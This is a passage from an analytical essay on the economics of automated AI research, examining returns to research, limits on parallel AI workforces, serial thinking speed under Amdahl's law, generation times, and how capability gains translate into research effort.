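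A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out bottlenecks. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each task keeps a constant share of total costs however abundant the other tasks become. If the remaining human tasks are instead hard to replace, each additional AI worker adds less and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". They think such bottlenecks are important, but find that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset them. This fits the history of research tools reasonably well, since tools kept taking over tasks but too slowly to offset the bottlenecks in the remaining human work.

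Even above the threshold, growth can take many decades to become explosive if the feedback is only slightly stronger than diminishing returns. The effects of automation also build up well before that point. In the same model, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate.

### Head counts when AI does part of the work

The measurement problem is worse in recent data because AI agents are writing more of companies' code, so the number of employees reflects less of the work that goes into research.

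Suppose a company doubles its research staff every year, and AI assistance makes each researcher 1.5 times as productive as the year before. Total effort then triples each year. If A also triples, r is 1, but an analyst who counts only staff would calculate ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58. The analyst would overestimate the returns to human research because the staff count omits the AI systems' contribution.

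The algebra for AI agents in recent data is the same as for older tools, but the right correction is clearer. A compiler might still help AI researchers after automation, so removing its contribution from r could be a mistake. The agents are an early part of the workforce that the forecaster plans to add, so their work should be counted as research effort. Leaving it out makes the forecast overstate acceleration.

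Cunningham and colleagues count AI labour in their index of research effort and weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that research effort is now growing much faster than it used to. They still keep effort growth at threefold a year in their calibration, because they don't know the spending shares and their figure for efficiency growth comes from a 2024 study.

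A 100-fold increase in AI labour may add less to research effort than it appears to. Suppose coding assistance rose from 0.05 percent of research spending to 5 percent over the six months. Weighting each step of that growth by the share at the time gives a rise in effort of about 5 percent. Applying the final share to all of the growth would give about 26 percent, which is too high because the share was tiny for most of that growth. With a final share of 20 percent, the first method would give roughly 22 percent. These figures cover only the amount of AI labour, and improvements in its quality would add to them.

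Correcting the head count can also introduce the opposite error. The simple ratio of growth rates equals r only in balanced growth, and growth is no longer balanced after a sudden rise in AI labour. Suppose λ and β are both 0.6, so that r is 1, and both A and effort have been growing at a logarithmic rate of 1.1 a year (tripling annually). If growth in effort then jumps to 1.5, growth in A takes time to respond. An analyst who measured effort perfectly would at first estimate r as 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, and might conclude that returns had fallen, although neither exponent had changed. At these values, half the gap would take about a year to close.

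For the years when AI assistance was spreading quickly, estimates of r based on staff counts will therefore tend to be too high, and those based on a complete count of effort too low. Fitting the full equation to dated records would avoid both problems, since it doesn't assume balanced growth. But this requires knowing how much AI labour companies used in each period, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research.

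## How far adding more researchers at once speeds up research

How much progress AI labour produces when companies add a great deal of it at once depends on the parallel exponent, λ, so even a full record of that labour wouldn't be enough to work it out. Economists have estimated λ from human workforces that grew slowly. Some of the reasons λ is below 1 for people don't apply to copies of an AI model, but copies have other problems.

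### Why λ is below 1 for people

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling every input to research does not guarantee twice the output. A manufacturer who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two descriptions of a new algorithm are no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

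Keeping up with other people's results also takes time. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community in which each researcher gets turns at random moments. On each turn, a researcher who is up to date makes a discovery, and one who is behind catches up. After a discovery, only the person who made it is up to date, and others catch up one by one until someone who is up to date makes the next discovery. If each researcher gets one turn a month on average, 100 researchers make about 8 discoveries a month and 10,000 make about 80. A hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up discovery about tenfold, so λ is about 0.5, even though everyone in the model is equally able and nobody duplicates work.

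Average talent may also fall as a field grows, if it hires the most able people first. Erdil and colleagues warn that even dividing research spending by wages may not correct for this, because the next person hired may be less productive than the average researcher.

Erdil and colleagues report that a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Measurement error may explain some of this. For example, if a study measures effort by patent filings, a change in patent law can alter the number of filings even if research stays the same, which makes the estimate of λ too low.

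Forecasters of AI progress have used very different values of λ. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model set λ at 0.7. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a critique of the model, lowered λ to 0.1 and found that full automation arrived five years later under the best-guess settings. A reply put the delay at two or three years under other settings. The value of λ matters far more after automation, when the workforce jumps.

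| Source of λ | λ | Speedup from a thousandfold larger workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the chess engine Stockfish | 0.39 | 15 |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 0.70 | 126 |
| No duplication or coordination costs | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Average used by Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 16,000 |

### What copies of one model avoid

Falling talent is the easiest cause to rule out for AI labour, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. If λ is 0.6 for people, and their average talent falls by 10 percent each time the workforce doubles, λ would be about 0.71 for researchers of equal talent. A thousandfold increase in researchers would then make progress 133 times as fast, instead of 63. If β stayed the same, r would rise by 18 percent. But a forecaster who has already adjusted the growth of human labour for falling quality, as Greenblatt did, would count the effect twice by making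 this correction.

Coordination should also get easier. Trammell notes that new copies of an AI model can start with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and identical context (the text it is working from). They can share code and experiment logs without first needing years of education. He also presumes that AI models won't leave a company to found competitors, as human researchers do, so firms would duplicate less of each other's work.

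The forum post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* adds that a company can apply any fine-tune (a round of extra training) to every copy of a model, and that all copies can understand what one of them writes. A commenter doubts that anyone could merge a million separately fine-tuned copies into one model that is good at all their tasks. The commenter also reports sometimes being baffled in the morning by code they wrote the night before, so having the same brain does not guarantee understanding.

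If copies could absorb every discovery instantly, all of them would stay at the front in the model of innovation and assimilation, and λ would rise to 1. But reading takes computing power. Suppose each of the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' forecast wrote a 500-token summary of its work every day. To read them all, a copy would have to process 10 billion tokens, 20,000 times the roughly 500,000 tokens in the forecast for a day's work. Reading a token takes less computing power than writing one, but not 20,000 times less. Most copies would have to rely on a small selection of the results, and choosing the right selection for each copy is a hard problem.

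### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. Suppose a model picks its research direction at random from the 1,000 it can generate. A thousand copies working independently would cover about 632 of them. Ten thousand would cover nearly all 1,000, but nine-tenths of their work would be duplication. A shared list of assignments would prevent the duplication, but adding copies still wouldn't produce a direction outside the 1,000.

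Shared errors have a similar effect on judgment. Suppose N researchers each estimate how well an idea will work, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent researchers. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent judges, and a million copies are worth ten. The value of extra opinions stops growing altogether, which a power law such as E^λ can't represent.

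Trammell writes that today's AI models have much less cognitive diversity than a human team of the same size, which he calls a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He does not measure the difference. He expects it to reverse eventually, as companies fine-tune copies differently and let them keep learning while they work. But copies that have learned different things no longer have identical weights, so a company that wants more diversity will probably have to give up some of the easy sharing that identical weights allow.

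Early evidence from teams of AI agents suggests that these advantages and disadvantages roughly cancel out. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an analysis by Ord in which using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This implies a λ between 0.48 and 0.70, similar to the values for people. In one comparison, a team of four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, but could in theory finish in half the time. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

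Naam (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he accepts that extra agents solve many problems faster, but argues that their help with harder problems often fades very quickly and may stop. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern. Ord's range is the more relevant evidence if AI progress consists mostly of steps that a single copy could manage given time, while Naam's evidence is more relevant if progress depends on breakthroughs that no single copy could make. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, counts against the strongest version of Naam's view, because many people attribute it to a large swarm of agents. But we can't tell from it how much a smaller swarm would have achieved.

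### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is constant, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the workforce already is. Ho and Whitfill objected that no number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, models the same problem in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. His example is a robot factory, where any number of engineers would still have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

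Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let researchers replace successive rounds of research by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device large enough just to store them all.

Chai (2026) gives a more practical model of the same limit in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, treating a project as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. Suppose a project has 1,000 equally long steps in 50 layers of 20, and each step depends on every step in the layer before. Twenty agents would finish 20 times as fast as one, but a thousand would be no faster than twenty. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* tested real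 agents and found that adding more could help greatly on tasks that divide easily, but often helped little or even made performance worse on more sequential tasks.

Trammell therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, carry it out side by side, and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes in parallel. So would Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Effective research effort is then either the raw research inputs or the amount that parallelization technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. If P is the largest research effort that current methods can absorb, the simplest way to put this into the Jones equation is

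dA/dt = min(E, P)^λ · A^(1−β)

While E is below P, this equation is the same as the old one. Once E exceeds P, extra researchers add nothing until P rises. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, the record of human research contains almost no information about P, just as it contains none about the effects of faster thinking.

Growth after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling, P, rises. Suppose P is proportional to A^m, while the AI workforce grows in proportion to A. Once the ceiling limits research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λm−β), so growth accelerates if m is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r.

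Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If P rises at least as fast as research inputs, the conventional forecast of an explosion survives.
- If P rises more slowly than that, but faster than growing difficulty requires, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If P rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

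The table calculates these with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which gives r = 1.5. The ceiling limits research from the start, and the first doubling of A takes 30 days. The last row adds a case where the ceiling rises too slowly even for steady growth.

| m | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Days for ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 174 | Conventional explosion |
| 0.8 | 95% | 237 | Slower explosion |
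| 0.67 | 100% | 300 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 107% | 418 | Slowing growth |

In this model, if A has grown more slowly than research inputs, so that r is below 1, the old forecast of no explosion still holds, because a ceiling can only slow research. If A has grown faster than inputs, the outcome also depends on m. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96, based on OpenAI's staff and computers, would therefore still rule out an explosion. Their central estimate of 1.89 for language models would allow one only if m were above 0.53.

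Adding more researchers at once speeds up research only up to a ceiling. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast this ceiling rises, and he proposes measuring it with increasingly large teams of AI agents. Better coordination would raise the ceiling, but part of it comes from experiments and training runs that take a fixed time no matter how many researchers there are.

### A thousandfold increase with and without a ceiling

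A thousandfold or greater increase in the number of researchers is well within the range of current forecasts. Chan and colleagues take their figure of 500,000 tokens per workday from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote that many on average in runs of up to eight hours. Their estimate of 20 million researchers assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research. They add that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce would grow another 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

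However, the 20 million is the number of workdays completed per day, not the number of copies running at once. A copy working around the clock at ten times human speed would complete 30 eight-hour workdays every day, so about 670,000 copies could do all the work. Fewer copies are easier to coordinate, so the ceiling is less of a problem if AI researchers are fast.

Suppose a company replaces 5,000 human researchers with 5 million AI researchers who work at human speed. Before the switch, A had been doubling every eight months, and λ is 0.6. The table shows the immediate effect for three values of the ceiling.

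| Most researchers that can usefully work at once | Speedup | Approximate time for A to double |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 63 times | 4 days |
| 1 million | 24 times | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 6 times | 40 days |

With a ceiling of 100,000 researchers, 98 percent of the AI workforce contributes nothing, though progress is still six times as fast as before. In reality, the benefit of extra researchers would probably decline gradually rather than stop at an exact number.

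Trammell thinks the switch from people to machines might cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, because copies are easier to coordinate. If the jump raised the ceiling from 100,000 to 1 million, progress in this example would be four times as fast. But he stresses that the ceiling would still be finite. The jump raises P without changing m, so if m is below 1, the growing workforce eventually reaches the ceiling.

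The workforce might take a long time to reach the ceiling. If the jump left P at ten times the size of the workforce and m were 0.8, A would first have to improve 100,000-fold, which is close to the low end of Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how much software can improve at all. If m were 0.5, a 100-fold improvement would be enough. But for a workforce of 20 million, a tenfold margin would require methods that could put 200 million AI researchers to good use on the first day, which seems very unlikely. If the ceiling starts below the size of the workforce, it limits progress immediately.

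## Serial thinking speed as a research input

A company with more AI researchers than it can usefully employ at once could run fewer of them at higher speed. Estimates from human-driven progress can't show how much this would help, because human thinking speed barely varied.

### Speed compared with numbers

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000. Progress becomes 3.2 times as fast, because the newcomers duplicate work and have to coordinate. Suppose instead that the field keeps its original 1,000 researchers, but they and everything they wait for run ten times as fast. They try the same ideas in the same order and make the same mistakes, but finish a year's work in about five weeks. Progress is ten times as fast whatever λ is, because doing the same work faster adds no duplication. In this ideal case, the elasticity of progress with respect to thinking speed,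 s, is 1.

The difference matters when the stock of chips is fixed. If the same chips could run either 10 million researchers at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed, both workforces would do the same amount of thinking per day, but with λ at 0.5 and no waiting, the smaller, faster one would make progress about seven times as fast.

Two forecasts estimate the effects of thinking speed and researcher numbers separately. In one, Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research, so labour has an exponent of 0.5. They set λ, the exponent that captures diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel, at 0.6. Thinking 30 times as fast then makes progress about 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5), while having 30 times as many researchers makes it only about 2.8 times as fast (30^(0.5 × 0.6)).

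The other forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon overtakes people at AI research. Someone who works 30 times as fast with the same chips has one-thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that each hour would be 22 percent as productive, so that person would get about 7 times as much done in the same calendar time (30 × 0.22).

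| Forecast | 30 times the speed | 30 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 7 | 3 |

The forecasts agree closely, but neither rests on much data. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on λ. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 22 percent comes from a poll of six AI safety researchers, who expected, at the median, to work at 60 percent of their current pace with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because they thought research at leading companies depends more on computing power. Without that adjustment, the same reasoning would give a speedup of about 14 instead of 7. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

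If making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers, the returns to research depend on how a company uses its efficiency gains. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a β of 0.25. When a doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. If that doubling instead doubled each researcher's speed, the same exponents would give an r of 0.5/0.25, or 2. The 1.2 may already include part of this difference, because Davidson and Houlden convert gains in thinking speed into an equivalent number of extra copies.

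### From tokens per second to working speed

An AI system's working speed depends on how fast it generates text and on the amount of text it needs to solve a problem, which can be large. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that the automated researchers of 2027 would generate about 400 tokens a second, and up to about 2,000 on a small supply of specialised chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day's research work takes 500,000 tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The table combines these figures, with a slower rate for comparison, to show how long an AI system would take to do eight hours of human work.

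| Tokens per second | If the work takes 50,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 minutes | 83 minutes | 14 hours |
| 400 | 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 2,000 | 25 seconds | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |

At 400 tokens a second, an AI researcher would be about 23 times as fast as a person on the central estimate. That estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of about 2 to 230 times. A system that reasons at great length could be slower than a person, as in the top right of the table. These times exclude waiting for programs to run.

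AI researchers can also work around the clock, which triples their output per calendar day compared with someone who works eight hours. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) includes this factor of three in its assumption that AI researchers would be 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland add that the first such systems might be slower and fewer if each problem takes a lot of computing, though they expect costs to fall quickly.

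### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run. Amdahl's law, which computer architects use to calculate the benefit of speeding up part of a program, gives the overall effect. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work can go S times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, thinking ten times as fast makes them only 1.8 times as fast overall. In Duraisamy's example, speeding up 40 percent of the work by a factor of 90 makes the whole about 65 percent faster. Even infinitely fast thinking can't raise the total speedup above 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of time originally spent thinking.

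| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Amdahl's law also implies that s falls as researchers think faster, because s equals the share of elapsed time they spend thinking. If that share is 50 percent at human speed, it drops to 9 percent when they think ten times as fast, with the rest of their time spent waiting. An experiment that measured s near human speed would therefore overstate the benefit of much higher speeds. Using efficiency gains for speed raises r, but that increase would also shrink as thinking gets faster.

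The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that people keep doing the same experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that an AI system that makes coding about 100 times as fast, but leaves the choice of experiments to people, would speed up progress fivefold. Under Amdahl's law, coding would have to take up about 80 percent of all elapsed time to produce that gain. Their forecast instead assumes that the company reorganises its research.

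For example, a company might now give its most important team a fifth of its computing power. Giving that team all of it would make the team perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding were nearly instant, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and might go five times as fast. AI coders could also check every experiment for bugs beforehand, stop runs that fail overnight when nobody is now watching, and find smaller experiments that answer the same question.

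These are sensible ways to reduce waiting, but multiplying guesses about them can easily overstate the speedup. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for an AI system that can do all research tasks, they got a speedup of 417. They considered this too high and chose 25 instead, based mostly on surveys.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the AI 2027 forecast, adds up the forecast's estimates of how long people would take, without AI help, to get from the automated coder to a system far better than people at every cognitive task. The total is well over a century. The forecast cuts this to about a year by assuming speedups that rise from 5 to 2,000. If the tasks stayed the same, a 2,000-fold speedup would be possible only if less than four and a half hours of each year's work couldn't go faster. Amdahl's law doesn't refute the figure, because part of the assumed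 gain comes from AI researchers choosing better experiments, not just thinking faster. But nearly all of today's waiting would still have to disappear.

### Companies with slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much progress would suffer if researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total computing, measured in years of running one H100, a widely used AI chip.

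| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has expanded fast | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

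AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If losing speed, staff and talent slows progress that much, he argues, gaining them should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. Chan and colleagues argue more briefly along the same lines, suggesting that progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

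By Amdahl's law, slowing researchers down can have a larger effect than speeding them up by the same factor. If researchers now spend half their time waiting, making them ten times slower stretches two months of work to 11 months, a slowdown of 5.5 times. Making them ten times faster shortens it to 1.1 months, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Slow researchers could therefore cripple a company even if fast ones would bring only a modest benefit.

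Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this kind of objection. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and who ask the same question about automation, with human speed as the big improvement. Unless we have a particular reason to think that the benefits of speed run out near the human level, we should expect roughly the same gain from the next step up as the aliens would get from reaching our level. This is a good answer to anyone who simply assumes that people are near the limit. But the share of time that researchers spend waiting is evidence about how close people are to that limit, and a company could measure it.

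Greenblatt and Lifland also ask readers to ignore that some computations take a minimum amount of time. In the literal version of the story, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on one training run. In reality it would have about five weeks for that run and would have to spread the work over many more chips. The guess of 20 therefore accounts for how much computing power researchers have but not for how long each computation takes. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* doubted that ten times as many chips would make a training run ten times as fast, because moving data between chips takes time.

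Another commenter objected that today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each employee and too little time for a normal training run, so it would probably fail completely. A company that had always faced those conditions would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of its testing. It would still be slower than a real AI company, but the commenter could not guess by how much. If the same is true of automation, progress might speed up modestly at first and then more as AI researchers redesign their methods around abundant thinking.

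The guess of 20 is also less extreme than the 50-fold speed suggests. Greenblatt and Lifland discount heavily for duplicated work, so increasing the number of researchers from 4,000 to 200,000 contributes a factor of only about 3. The remaining factor of about 6 comes from higher speed and better researchers together, and is close to the other two forecasts' estimates for a 30-fold increase in speed alone.

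### Generation time and vertical asymptotes

Waiting also affects how an intelligence explosion would unfold over many rounds of improvement. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build the generation time. The Jones equation leaves this out because it treats progress as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

This simplification matters a lot when growth is explosive. Suppose dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years. Then A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose improvements arrive only once a year, each adding A² to A. Then A rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A still grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

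For A to approach a vertical asymptote, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Write T_n for the length of round n and ΔA_n for the gain in that round. Ord proves that A has a vertical asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
- The sum ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit.

If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. When rounds shrink this fast, progress has a vertical asymptote even if each round adds only the same small amount. But if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains from each round.

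Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers take over making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Speed has a vertical asymptote at four years because each doubling takes less time than the last, even though the gain per round stays at a factor of two.

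Growth can also keep accelerating forever without an asymptote, though this is rare among continuous equations. One example is dA/dt = A·log A, which might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. Power laws can't produce this kind of growth, because any exponent on A above 1, even 1.001, leads to infinity in finite time. But once rounds have a minimum length, faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is the normal result whenever the gain per round grows faster than A.

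An r above 1 therefore implies acceleration but not necessarily an asymptote, and growth rates can rise with or without one. If A grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, A would be roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at all times. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because its existence depends on the whole future course of the returns and the generation time.

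The Jones equation remains a reasonable approximation as long as A takes longer to double than a generation lasts. If r is 3, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the fifth takes less than five days. If a new generation of AI researchers arrived only every 90 days, sustaining that pace would require each generation to be roughly half a million times as efficient as the one before. The forecast therefore depends on much shorter gaps between generations, or on gains that take effect before the next full training run.

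### What limits the generation time

Generation time is the sum of thinking and waiting, so the waiting that Amdahl's law describes also limits how short a generation can get. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, nine for research and three for training the new model, and each generation of researchers thinks twice as fast as the last. The table compares generation times when training also speeds up and when it always takes three months.

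| Generation | Length if training also speeds up (months) | Length if training stays at three months |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 7.5 |
| Third | 3 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| First ten together | 24 | 48 |

In the second column, infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months. In the third, the generation time never falls below three months. If each generation then doubled A, A would eventually grow at a constant 16-fold a year. Ord considers a similar path plausible, in which growth accelerates while generation times fall, continues at a fast but constant rate, and finally slows as A approaches a limit. He stresses that the constant rate could still be dangerous, since progress at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into a year.

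Ord's examples of feedback loops in AI range in length from decades for a successor to the most advanced chipmaking technology, through months for better training methods, to seconds for redesigning the software around a model. The short loops don't remove the floor, because each improves only a small part of the system. An AI agent that repeatedly rewrites its own supporting software will probably run out of useful changes unless the underlying model improves too.

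According to Chan and colleagues, the most important slow process is probably training, since the largest runs can take three months or more. A training run adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Trammell notes that more computing power allows more experiments to run in parallel, but shortening a single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is roughly fixed, so most of the speedup would have to come from software.

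However, the three-month length of a training run is partly a choice. A company could stop after one month and use a third of the computing on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective training compute, which combines chips and software, has grown about tenfold a year, so cutting it to a third would set the company back nearly six months. If progress were ten times as fast, the setback would be less than three weeks. Long runs therefore become less attractive as research accelerates, because a model that takes three months to train would be out of date before it was finished.

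This supports the version of Davidson and Houlden's model that includes retraining, in which developers use efficiency gains to halve training time each time the pace of progress doubles. Shortening a run from three months to one day without losing capability would take a 90-fold gain in efficiency, provided that the number of training steps fell in proportion. That is just under two orders of magnitude, out of the 6 to 16 that Davidson and Houlden think remain after full automation. Retraining from scratch would therefore delay an explosion but probably not prevent it. However, their version has no minimum training time, and Ord expects there to be one.

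Developers could also avoid retraining by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues mention this workaround but think it is unclear how far it can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes would slow progress. Davidson and Houlden suspect that the returns to such improvements may diminish steeply when the underlying model stays the same. If so, companies would progress quickly for a while between training runs, but the length of the runs would still limit the pace over several generations. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, both for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

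## How gains in AI capability convert into research effort

A company that makes its AI software more efficient can run more AI systems as researchers, run them faster, or train more capable ones. Forecasters often treat a more capable system as equivalent to some number of older ones doing the same research. They can't estimate that number from data on human-driven progress, because human researchers had much the same brains over that period.

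### The constant human brain

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out that "essentially constant human brain architectures" had produced all known technological progress. He described asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky saw Moore's law as a measure of how fast human engineers could solve a series of increasingly hard problems, so it should change if the engineers changed. He used the Lucas critique to argue that forecasters need a model of the engineers and the problems, not just the trend they produced.

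He also expected better minds to matter more than extra ones, arguing that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output, even though a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He thought that using computing power to run more minds would help least, larger or faster minds more, and better-designed minds most. The formula E = kA ignores this ranking, so the Jones equation applies λ to a gain in capability as if it led to the same duplication of work as adding researchers.

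Hanson objected that such abstractions are easy to invent and hard to check, and preferred concepts that had proved useful in familiar cases. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague qualitative predictions. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to include capability in the research production function, but it doesn't provide a value for capability's exponent. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is also probably much larger than the gap between one AI model and the next.

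### What differences among people can show

People differ in research ability, so the human record gives some evidence of how ability affects output. If a company's best researchers achieve several times as much as its typical ones with the same resources, ability clearly matters, and an analyst could estimate how output rises with it. Greenblatt and Lifland reason this way when they imagine a company staffed by copies of the world's best researchers.

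But a productivity gap between individual researchers doesn't directly predict how fast a whole field would progress. The best researchers often have better colleagues and more computing power, which makes their own advantage look larger than it is. Others would also have made some of their discoveries a few months later. However, a field made up entirely of such researchers might achieve things that a few of them among ordinary colleagues cannot.

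The biological evidence is weaker still. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence, so brain size accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in intelligence. He warns that other factors, such as childhood nutrition, could explain part of the correlation. Human differences are therefore useful evidence about AI systems within the human range, but poor evidence about systems well above it. To use this evidence, an analyst would also have to convert human ability into a measure of AI progress, such as benchmark scores.

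### The three-factor condition

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to explain intelligence by asking only how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. This splits their core feedback loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI and back, into measurable links. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(returns to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to A) > 1

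Both responses are elasticities. Under E = kA, a 1 percent rise in A always raises effort by 1 percent, so the product of the two elasticities is 1 and the condition simplifies to r > 1. The longer version does not assume that effort is proportional to A, but it still relies on a single index of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty that together best explain the recorded scores, so models that took different tests can be compared. The size of a point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the condition, because a larger unit would raise one response and lower the other by the same factor.

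For the returns to research, they use a value of 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the response of capability to A, they use 6.5. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They have almost no evidence on the response of effort to capability, so they leave it as an unknown, x:

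1 × 6.5 × x > 1

The solution is x > 0.15, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

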